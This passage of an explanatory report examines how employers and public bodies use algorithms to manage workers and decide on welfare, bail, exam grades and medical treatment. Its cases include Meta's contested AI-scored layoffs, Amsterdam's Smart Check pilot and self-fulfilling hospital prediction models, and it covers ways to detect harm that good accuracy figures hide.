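| Calls them on the day | $300 | $7.50 |
| Tells them a week ahead | $300 | $22.50 |

The café saves $75 by calling people on the day, and the two baristas together lose the same amount. A week's notice would give each of them back $15 at no cost to the café, provided the forecast is already accurate a week ahead. If it isn't, the café must either pay for some idle hours or leave staff to bear the cost of short notice.

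### When sick leave looks like low output

In May 2026 Meta told nearly 8,000 employees, about 10% of its workforce, that they were losing their jobs. On 13 July, 26 of them sued anonymously, accusing Meta of breaking laws that protect workers who are disabled, pregnant or on medical leave, as Wiessner (2026) reports in *Meta Used AI to Target Workers With Medical Conditions for Layoffs*. They allege that Meta chose whom to cut using AI tools that measured each person's productivity and token use. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so token use is a rough measure of how much someone uses AI. The plaintiffs say the tools scored their productivity while they were on protected leave, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*.

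Meta says the claims lack merit and that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI". Even if that is true, those people may have relied on the scores. Kentucky's judges also made every bail decision themselves, and the recommendations still changed what they decided.

An accurate count of output can disadvantage someone who has been ill. Suppose one engineer finishes 10 tasks a week but spends 8 weeks of a 26-week period on medical leave, while another finishes 8 tasks a week without a break. The first completes 18 × 10 = 180 tasks and the second 26 × 8 = 208. A manager who dismisses the engineer with the lower total will dismiss the faster one. Dividing each total by weeks worked would reverse the ranking. No court has established whether Meta's tools made this adjustment.

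In 2020, a court in Bologna found that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The riders had been absent, but the system did not account for their reasons.

### Proving how an employer used AI

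On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused to block the Meta layoffs, which were due to begin five days later. He held that losing a job was not the "irreparable harm" that an emergency order requires (Wiessner, 2026, *Judge Won't Block Meta From Laying Off Workers*). The day before, he had said he would look more closely at four plaintiffs on work visas (Law360, *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts*).

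A private arbitrator will decide whether Meta discriminated. Orrick said he might reconsider his ruling if the parties produced evidence on "whether and how AI was used". The plaintiffs' request for a longer-lasting order was still pending.

Such evidence is hard for employees to get because, as Orrick put it, "they were not in the rooms where it happened". Wiessner (2026), in *Meta Employees' Lawsuit*, adds that most American workers, including these plaintiffs, have signed agreements to take disputes to arbitration, so they cannot bring a class action or put their case to a jury. Companies say arbitration is faster and cheaper than court, but it is also confidential. Christine Webber, an employment lawyer not involved in the case, points out that a worker who proved a system was discriminatory could not tell colleagues.

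Secrecy is a particular problem for claims about software because the evidence is often statistical. Suppose a company dismisses 10% of its staff overall but 20% of the 500 who took medical leave. That is 100 people, compared with about 50 under an even-handed process. None of the 100 can see that pattern from their own case.

In *Meta Layoff Suit Serves As Early Test Of AI Bias Claims*, lawyer Manny Starr treats the suit as a guide to what evidence employees should preserve.

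### Targets for using AI

The plaintiffs also say that Meta based performance reviews partly on how far employees had adopted AI. Employers can easily count the tokens each employee uses, but the count is a poor measure of good work. An engineer can double it by asking for the same report twice, and someone on sick leave uses none.

There is little direct evidence of how such targets affect quality. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on when AI helps. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) summarise two of these in *Position*. In one, access to AI raised the productivity of customer support staff by 15% on average. The least skilled gained up to 36%, and the most experienced gained very little. In the other, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task beyond the AI's abilities, and those who used the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

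Suppose an analyst has 100 tasks and uses AI on the 50 where it helps. Her employer then sets a target of using it on 80. If AI lowers her chance of a right answer by 19 percentage points on each of the extra 30 tasks, she will make about six more mistakes (30 × 0.19 = 5.7), and her score for AI use will go up. Models have improved greatly since that 2023 experiment, so there are probably fewer tasks where AI makes her less accurate, but such a target still rewards her for using AI on them.

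Usage targets can also make appraisals less fair. Cho and colleagues, two of whom work at Samsung, argue that rewards for using AI work well only when everyone has similar access and incentives. If an employer ranks staff against each other, those with better tools can place higher, and the rest have less reason to develop their own skills. An employer that doesn't measure AI use can still force it by setting output targets that are hard to meet without AI. Cho and colleagues base their argument on other people's experiments and did not measure the effect of usage targets themselves.

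Employers have a reason to encourage staff to try AI, because learning to use it takes time and the benefits may come later. They could pay for that time and still appraise people on the quality of their work.

### Which harms employers fix

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan studied what happens after AI harms workers. They searched 577 reports in the AI Incident Database, which Hoffmann also used, and found 71 incidents between 2008 and 2023 in which employers' AI harmed their own workers. They counted platforms as employers of the drivers, sellers and video makers who depend on them.

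They sorted the incidents into four types. In algorithmic labour, AI causes harm while doing a job, as when a news site's software chose a photograph of the wrong person. The second type is algorithmic management. In algorithmic recommendation, a platform's software ranks or removes what people sell or publish. The last type, data misuse, had only three incidents, so they left it out of the analysis.

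For each incident, they recorded whether the employer had changed the technology, stopped using it or paid compensation, any of which counted as a fix. They also recorded whether the harm fell within the workers' professional expertise, whether the workers had labour market power (a protected profession or above-average pay), and how the workers responded. They then looked for combinations of these conditions that tended to go with a fix. The table gives the results for algorithmic management. Some incidents appear in more than one row.

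| Workers | Response | Incidents fixed |
|---|---|---|
| With labour market power | Any | 6 of 7 |
| With labour market power and expertise | Internal complaint | 3 of 3 |
| Without expertise | Legal action | 7 of 9 |
| Without expertise | Collective action | 2 of 3 |

The first row includes teachers in Houston who sued over software that evaluated them, and junior doctors at Stanford who wrote an open letter after an algorithm gave them 7 of the first 5,000 Covid vaccines. Both groups were hard to replace, but they still had to organise. Expertise made no difference in this row. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan suggest this is because the software's criteria are hidden and compete with the workers' own judgement of good work.

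Expertise seemed to matter more when AI did the work itself. Among such incidents where the affected workers took no action, employers fixed 5 of 7 when the workers had both expertise and labour market power, and 3 of 5 when they had neither, a difference too small to mean much.

With so few incidents, these figures can only suggest a pattern. The paper also reports that employers fixed 26% of all incidents, although its other figures imply 46% (33 of 71). The database relies on journalists, who rarely hear about internal complaints that failed. This may explain the perfect record in the second row. The most plausible finding is that people in weak positions depend heavily on the law, which is bad for workers who have signed away their right to sue.

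### What employers and workers report

Employers can argue that software applies the same criteria to everyone, which makes it harder for a manager to give the best shifts to friends. The software can also save time. The best evidence on productivity is the 15% gain in customer support, but that came from a tool that helped staff do their work, not one that managed them.

The evidence on fairness is mixed. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan cite research suggesting that platforms in poorer countries have made informal work more formal. They also cite a survey that found much lower job satisfaction at the grocery delivery company Instacart than at other food delivery platforms, so the design of the system matters. But the sociologist Ya-Wen Lei compared two groups of Chinese delivery workers and found that those under algorithmic management felt more exploited, even where conditions were otherwise similar.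 Applying a rule consistently can also be unfair, as it was when Deliveroo treated every absence alike.

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Managers often said the tools improved their decisions, but also worried about unclear accountability, logic they could not easily follow and poor protection of workers' health.

Workers have more reason to notice mistakes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. Unlike the insurers' overturn rate, this figure includes people who never appealed, so it suggests that wrongful deactivations were common. However, the survey relied on self-reports and covered only one state.

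### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) sets rules for companies that organise work through apps and websites, such as ride-hailing and food delivery. Its rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees. The directive does not cover Meta or Starbucks, but the EU AI Act covers some of the systems that ordinary employers use.

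Platforms may not use automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, to collect data while the worker is not working or offering to work, or to infer health, disability or union membership. They must tell workers what they monitor, the main factors in automated decisions and how much weight each has. They must give workers' representatives this information before a system comes into use.

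Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. The staff who oversee the system must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. But the directive requires only "sufficient" staff and sets no minimum time per case, so a hurried reviewer could still approve whatever the software recommends.

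The right to an explanation covers decisions that an automated system "supported" as well as those it made alone. A platform therefore could not avoid explaining a dismissal by replying, as Meta did, that people made the decision. Courts can order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential evidence. If a worker presents facts that suggest the platform dismissed them for using these rights, the platform must prove it had another reason. In the bonus example, if a rule like this cut the perceived risk of dismissal from 2% to 1%, the expected loss from complaining would fall from $400 to $200, which would make complaining worthwhile.

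Member states had to write these rules into national law by 2 December 2026, and only 4 of the 27 did so: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*).

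The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that implement directives late, as it did in 2025 when it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers. Meanwhile, platform workers in most countries have to rely on older laws, which can take years to enforce. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending drivers who had low ratings or were suspected of fraud, without proper human review. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned suspensions between 2018 and 2022 (Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026)). Uber says it dropped those policies years ago and will appeal (ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026)).

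## How staff and the public lose trust in a system that passes its tests

The EU directive gives platform workers written reasons, a review and a human decision. These rights help a worker overturn a wrongful dismissal, and may also make a justified one easier to accept. Acceptance depends partly on trust in the output, which is the belief that a score or recommendation is right. It also depends on legitimacy, the belief that an organisation is entitled to make the decision in the way it does. A claimant who thinks a fraud score is accurate can still object to the city scoring people at all, and a judge can find a risk tool useless while accepting that courts may use it.

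### Reasons, a hearing and consistent treatment

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, puts legitimacy before fairness between groups, because equal error rates matter little if the organisation should not be making decisions that way at all. Companies, like governments, need legitimacy, because people who think a company is abusing its power may sue it, campaign for regulation or move to a competitor.

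Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that bureaucracies give reasons, check facts and hear challenges because officials are hard to read and prone to error. This is their reply to defenders of automation, who often point out that human minds are black boxes too. The procedures guard against two kinds of arbitrary decision, those where similar people get different answers depending on who handles the case, and those where everyone faces the same pointless rule, as when a coach picks a running team by the colour of the runners' sneakers.

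Software can apply a rule consistently but give people no way to add an important fact. The questionnaire behind Arkansas's home-care algorithm asked about foot problems, and one assessor recorded that a person had none because the person was an amputee.

People may approve of a process that is "not terribly accurate" if it has other good qualities, such as a chance to contest the decision, according to the textbook, which cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's 1988 research on how citizens judge legal procedures. By the same reasoning, people may reject an accurate decision if nobody explains it or listens to them.

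### How Amsterdam prepared Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing a welfare-fraud model called Smart Check in 2019, hoping to avoid another scandal like the one over Dutch childcare benefits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, based on an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

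Caseworkers screened each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit homes unannounced. More than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing. Smart Check was supposed to take over the screening, flag fewer people and find more of the real errors. The city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

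The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. They counted the model as fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of each group.

The first version failed that test. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, it wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one, and they did the opposite among cases that had not. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicion and traits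 common among non-Western applicants. The gap nearly disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

In internal tests, the new version was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. In *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the public Algorithm Register, the city promised that one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision. It also promised to train staff to avoid automation bias.

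### The people it would screen say no

The Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued", and it took no further part. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

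The city's own figures partly explain the objection. Caseworkers flagged about 70 of every 1,000 people. If more than half of those investigations found nothing, at least 35 people were investigated needlessly, compared with about 30 who had committed fraud. A better model could improve that ratio, but the council also objected to the suspicion itself. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the group had always considered the existing system discriminatory too.

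Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree. The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* later presented the case as an example of participation. It calls the council's input "valuable" and mentions that the city discontinued the algorithm, but not that the council had asked it to. The council could influence which facts the model used but not whether the city used one. Elected city councillors had even less say because they learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start.

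### What the live pilot showed

The pilot ran in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned, but in the opposite direction.

| Who did the screening | Nationality wrongly flagged more | Sex wrongly flagged more |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
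| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, the system was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found a bias against applicants with children, which the city had not looked for.

Smart Check probably flagged too many people because more than half of the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher cut-off would have fixed that. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Smart Check passed its tests before launch but failed with real applicants, so it is not an example of an accurate model that people rejected. The Participation Council had rejected it more than a year earlier.

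The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Stopping the pilot meant going back to the caseworkers, whose own bias the city had measured while building the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back was also a choice. In 2024 the city planned to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether staff bias affected who came under scrutiny, according to a draft letter to councillors, City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*.

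The same letter reports that applicants the city had refused gave much lower scores for respectful treatment and for trust in the city than those it had approved. The survey cannot show whether staff treated the refused applicants worse or whether they were simply upset about the refusal.

### England's exam grades in 2020

Amsterdam's officials stopped their model because it failed a test, but in England the public forced the government to abandon an algorithm that had passed its regulator's tests.

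The government cancelled the 2020 school exams because of the Covid pandemic. Teachers proposed a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then used a statistical model to work out how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from its results in earlier years, and handed out the grades in rank order. Suppose the model gives a class of 20 two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The pupil ranked third gets a B, however good her work is.

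Ofqual tested several methods on the previous year's results before choosing one. Its analysis found no evidence that the process had introduced bias between groups of pupils, and the model kept national results close to those of earlier years. But 39% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had proposed. Pupils could not appeal against their ranking, and nothing they had written that year could change the number of top grades their school received. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools in particular.

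The government gave way to protests four days after the A-level results came out and let each pupil keep the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. The share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. This made the new grades much less comparable with other years, but people found them easier to accept.

People may have accepted the teachers' grades more readily than the model's because the teachers had seen the pupils' work. A simpler reason is that nobody's grade went down in the switch and many went up. The model was also less accurate for individuals than for the country as a whole, so some pupils who complained were probably right about their own grades even though the national averages were stable.

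### The risk tool that judges ignored

Staff rarely need to protest against a tool, because they can often just ignore it. In 2010, Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a risk tool for sentencing, which the state introduced in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other legal officials there, including 15 criminal court judges. Only two judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it changing a decision. Others called it "useless" or "worthless". The state sentencing commission's analysis also found no effect on sentences.

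The tool scored defendants from 0 to 18, but judges never saw the score. If the score was low or high, a sentencing form displayed "Additional Information", meaning the judge should consider ordering a background report. Many judges had settled habits about when to order these reports, and nearly half found them unhelpful. A report could take 60 days or more, so ordering one for a low-risk defendant might mean a longer wait in jail. Some judges didn't know where on the form to look. One didn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview.

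Some judges distrusted algorithms, and one said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But a small majority supported using risk tools somewhere in the justice system, and many wanted more data. Pruss attributes the judges' neglect of the tool mainly to local habits, poor communication and the way the commission had changed it. Critics had called an earlier version racist, and the commission responded by hiding the scores. That made the tool less objectionable but removed information that some judges would have wanted.

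An outside audit in 2019 checked the tool's accuracy and fairness. It also projected that background reports would become more consistent between counties, assuming every judge would follow the tool.

Only 17% of those approached took part in the interviews, so judges interested in risk tools are probably overrepresented. That makes the lack of use more striking, but other states may differ. *Judging Risk* found that judges varied widely in their use of risk assessment and were divided in their attitudes towards it.

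### Using a score for protection

Some judges use a risk score mainly when it helps them defend a decision. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts about bail hearings. The judges often doubted the scores but relied on them when they had no time to read the file.

Judges also worried about how their decisions would look. In one county they talked about a local newspaper "rule", which was that they did not want to read about today's decision in tomorrow's paper. One judge admitted citing a low score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed began with the judge announcing that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges would say "despite" the score and then give their own view of the case.

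In Kentucky, a recommendation seemed to protect judges from blame. The judges Esthappan describes could also choose when to claim that protection. Esthappan concludes that they used scores selectively to justify harsher treatment, though the judge who cited a low score against a victim's wishes was being lenient. Interviews cannot establish how often either happened.

### How disuse wastes a good tool

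A tool can improve decisions only when it disagrees with the person using it and that person changes their mind. Suppose a caseworker is right in 70 cases out of 100 and a tool in 80. Both are right in 60 cases and both are wrong in 10. They disagree in the other 30, and the tool is right in 20 of those. A caseworker who always follows the tool gets 80 cases right, while one who follows it in a random fifth of the disagreements gets 72.

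A caseworker who mentions the tool only when it agrees with them can cite it in many cases without changing any decision. High agreement between a tool's output and staff decisions is therefore weak evidence that the tool has any influence. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said their decisions were often or always consistent with risk scores, but many of them might have made the same decisions without the scores.

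A tool that changes decisions at first may lose its influence. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that risk scores affected sentence length, but that judges seemed to use them less over time. It found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. According to Riley (2024), tools used before trial often have a negligible effect on the number of people in jail, and any benefit may fade within months.

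Staff can also make the output worse. Some court officers adjust the information they enter until the score matches their own opinion. A tool that was accurate in testing then bases its predictions on altered data.

People can abandon a good tool after seeing it make a mistake. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting staff make small adjustments may therefore be worth some loss of accuracy if they would otherwise ignore the tool.

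### Do explanations and human decisions seem fairer?

Experiments only partly support the idea that people want a human to decide. In 2018 Min Kyung Lee asked people to judge workplace decisions that she attributed to either a manager or an algorithm. They thought the two were about equally fair at assigning tasks and scheduling shifts, but thought the algorithm was less fair at hiring and appraisal, which seemed to need human judgement.

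Explanations have a less consistent effect. Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) tested several ways of explaining automated decisions about matters such as loans and insurance. The type of explanation affected how fair the decisions seemed mainly when people could compare several types, while the details of the case mattered more when they saw only one. An applicant normally gets a single explanation, so a better-written one may not make the decision seem much fairer.

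The outcome can matter more than either. In a 2020 experiment by Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu, people thought an algorithm was fairer when it decided in their favour. This affected their judgement more than being told that the algorithm was biased against some groups. The finding is also a reason to be cautious when interpreting Amsterdam's survey and the relief over England's exam grades. These experiments asked about imagined or minor decisions, so they are only a rough guide to how someone reacts to losing a benefit.

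### Trust that nobody has earned

Explanations may make decisions seem fairer, but they may also lead people to trust decisions that are wrong. Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested a prototype that recommended food, giving some people a real explanation and others a meaningless one that only looked like a reason. Both produced similar levels of trust. The study had just 30 participants, but it illustrates how an organisation could improve its ratings without improving anything else.

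Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to cover care for 100 people, 40 of whom would appeal and win. The insurer adds a reassuring explanation to its refusal letters, which persuades 20 of those 40 that the refusal was fair, so they don't appeal. The insurer's survey scores go up, but the number of people who go without care they were entitled to rises from 60 to 80.

Distrust can be as misplaced as trust. Amsterdam's applicants had good reason to object to Smart Check, but without it their applications went back to caseworkers who were also biased.

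## How to detect the harm when the model's figures look good

Organisations usually monitor a tool by comparing its predictions with what later happens. But when they use its scores to decide who gets treatment, bail or a loan, those decisions change what happens to people, or determine whether anyone finds out. The organisations then judge the tool by outcomes that their own decisions helped to produce.

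### Better figures and more deaths

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and keeps the treatment for patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prospects, but those tumours also respond best to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withdraws the treatment from the people it helps most, and they die sooner, as the model predicted. A prediction that helps to bring about its own outcome in this way is self-fulfilling.

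A common measure of such a model is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better score than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

In an invented version of the example, the model gives 100 of 200 patients a low score and the other 100 a high score. When the hospital treats everyone, 30 of the low scorers and 70 of the high scorers survive. When it stops treating the low scorers, only 10 of them survive.

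| | Everyone treated | Low scorers untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Low scorers who survive | 30 | 10 |
| High scorers who survive | 70 | 70 |
| Deaths | 100 | 120 |
| Survivors who had a high score | 70/100 = 70% | 70/80 = 87.5% |
| Non-survivors who had a low score | 70/100 = 70% | 90/120 = 75% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Before the change, the model ranks a survivor above a non-survivor in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and ties them in 42%. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. After the change, it ranks the survivor higher in 0.875 × 0.75 = 65.6% of pairs and ties them in 31.3%, so the AUC is 0.81. The AUC rises because the two groups' survival rates have moved further apart, even though twenty more people die.

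If the treatment never kills anyone, 70 of the 90 low scorers who died would have died even with it, and the other 20 died because the hospital withdrew it. The records don't show which patients were which. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that self-fulfilling predictions do damage even when they don't change the outcome, because they stop doctors learning from it.

### Worse figures and fewer deaths

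The AUC can also fall because a tool is working. A second, hypothetical hospital has never offered a preventive drug. Its model labels 100 patients high risk, of whom 40 die, and 100 low risk, of whom 10 die. The hospital then starts giving the drug to the high-risk group, where deaths fall from 40 to 20. The AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.60, although 20 fewer people die. A manager who looked only at the AUC might switch the tool off.

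*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warning that a patient with sepsis is about to have a dangerous drop in blood pressure. If doctors treat the patient in time, the drop doesn't happen, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

In an outside test, the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that disappointing results like these could come from a poor model or from successful treatment. To tell which, an evaluator has to know what doctors did after each alert.

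A change in the AUC can be interpreted only if the previous treatment policy is known. The first hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with good prospects. Patients with high scores still receive the same care, so a rise in the AUC must mean that those with low scores are doing worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple case where the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. Few real hospitals fit that description, but in simulations the problem arose with ordinary treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

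Calibration is a clearer warning sign in the first hospital, where the model predicts 30% survival for low scorers but only 10% survive. Under the same assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after launch only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where the treatment made no difference to the predicted outcome. They call such a model useless for treatment decisions. That is a little harsh, since dropping a treatment that doesn't prolong life still spares patients its side effects. But a vendor who claims that a tool's calibration has held steady and that the tool has saved lives needs to explain how both can be true.

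Retraining the model removes the warning, because a model trained on the first hospital's new records will predict 10% survival for low scorers, which is now correct. Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same loop in a hypothetical example about ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves ECMO for those above 10%. The transplant patients die without it, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%.

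*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, and looking separately at patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Those patients are useful evidence, but they may make the treatment look better than it is, because doctors probably chose them for seeming stronger than their scores indicated. Another approach is to predict each patient's survival both with and without treatment. In the invented hospital, this would have shown that low scorers had a 30% chance of survival with treatment and 10% without it, before anyone lost treatment. Such a model needs data from a randomised trial, or records of everything that affected both who got treated and how they fared.

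### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the label (the recorded outcome) exists only for some decisions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but a model trained on such records estimates whether an applicant will repay given that a loan officer has already judged them a good risk.

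*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can take a model as far from the right answer as its design allows. In a loan version of the proof's example, there are 90 applicants of one kind and 10 of another, all of whom would repay. The lender starts with a model that slightly favours the 10, accepting them and refusing the 90. All 10 repay, so retraining makes the model favour them as strongly as it can. The lender's repayment rate is perfect throughout, so nothing in its own figures would reveal that it is wrongly refusing the 90. The example is contrived, since this model can favour one kind of applicant only by marking down the other.

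One remedy is to keep refused applicants in the calculation and assume the worst about them, within a plausible range of repayment rates. In a lending simulation, this performed almost as well as a model with access to every outcome. A lender that knows nothing about the people it refuses has to use a range from 0% to 100%, which makes the guarantee much weaker.

Differences between decision-makers can also help supply the missing outcomes. If one loan officer refuses applicants whom another would accept, the second officer's records show whether such applicants repay. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses this idea to train models, and the bail study by Angelova and colleagues used a similar one to evaluate judges' decisions. A lender could also approve a few of its refusals at random and see who repays. Some of those loans would go bad, but the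 lender would learn outcomes that no analysis of the existing records can recover.

### Randomising who has the tool

van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a cluster randomised trial, which gives the tool to some randomly chosen doctors and withholds it from others, then compares their patients. In the first invented hospital, about 50% of patients would survive under doctors without the tool and 40% under doctors with it. The trial would reveal the harm without using the AUC at all. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, it would need nearly 400 patients in each group, and more if patients of the same doctor tend to fare alike.

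A before-and-after comparison takes fewer resources but is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention fell by 67% in New Jersey after the state moved from judges' discretion to an algorithmic assessment. They also warn that such tools are often introduced alongside wider reforms, which could have produced much of the change.

What a trial can show also depends on what the tool is compared with. Without a tool, many agencies would rank people by written categories, such as giving local residents priority for housing. A trial that compares caseworkers with and without a score can't show whether the score is better than those categories. A trial can also find no effect because staff didn't use the tool. In one large pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to software that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers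 largely ignored it.

Trials are also slow and expensive. Balcarcel and colleagues note that a trial can take several years, and by then patients and treatments may have changed so much that the model needs retraining and another trial.

### Trials that show the score only sometimes

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a single judge saw a risk score for even-numbered cases and no score for odd-numbered ones. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this design can give a wrong estimate of what would happen if the judge saw a score every time. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who sees a score in half the cases may pay it less attention than one who always sees it. But a judge who always sees a score may also stop responding to high-risk warnings if there are too many of them.

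An invented example shows how much judges' use of a tool's score can depend on how often they see it. In 20 of every 100 cases, the tool recommends detention and the judge would otherwise release the defendant. A judge who trusts the score more as it becomes familiar follows it in 40% of those disagreements if it appears in half of all cases, and in 70% if it appears in every case. A judge who tires of warnings follows it in 60% of the disagreements if it appears in half of all cases, and in 50% if it appears in every case.

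| Judge's behaviour | Extra detentions per 100 scored cases, score shown half the time | Extra detentions per 100 scored cases, score always shown |
|---|---|---|
| Warms to a familiar score | 8 | 14 |
| Tires of warnings | 12 | 10 |

A trial that shows the score in half the cases would underestimate the effect of a full launch on the first judge and overestimate it on the second. Raji and Liu recommend randomising by judge as well as by case. When they simulated judges using the Wisconsin data, changing the design altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. These figures depend on their assumptions about how judges behave, so they are not evidence that real judges behave that way. The Wisconsin researchers had found no sign that one case affected another, but their check kept the share of cases with a score the same, so it could not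 have detected this problem.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of decision aids and finds that only 51 took any account of repeated use. It separates several effects that an ordinary trial mixes together or misses. The figures below are invented.

| Staff, all tested in the same month | Correct decisions out of 100 |
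|---|---|
| Have never had the tool | 70 |
| Are using it for the first time | 78 |
| Have used it all year | 74 |
| Used it all year and have just lost it | 66 |

The immediate effect is a gain of 8. Habituation, the change that comes with repeated use, reduces this by 4, leaving an overall gain of 4. The skilling effect, measured after the tool is removed, is a loss of 4. A trial that compared only staff who always had the tool with staff who never did would measure the overall gain but not the other three effects.

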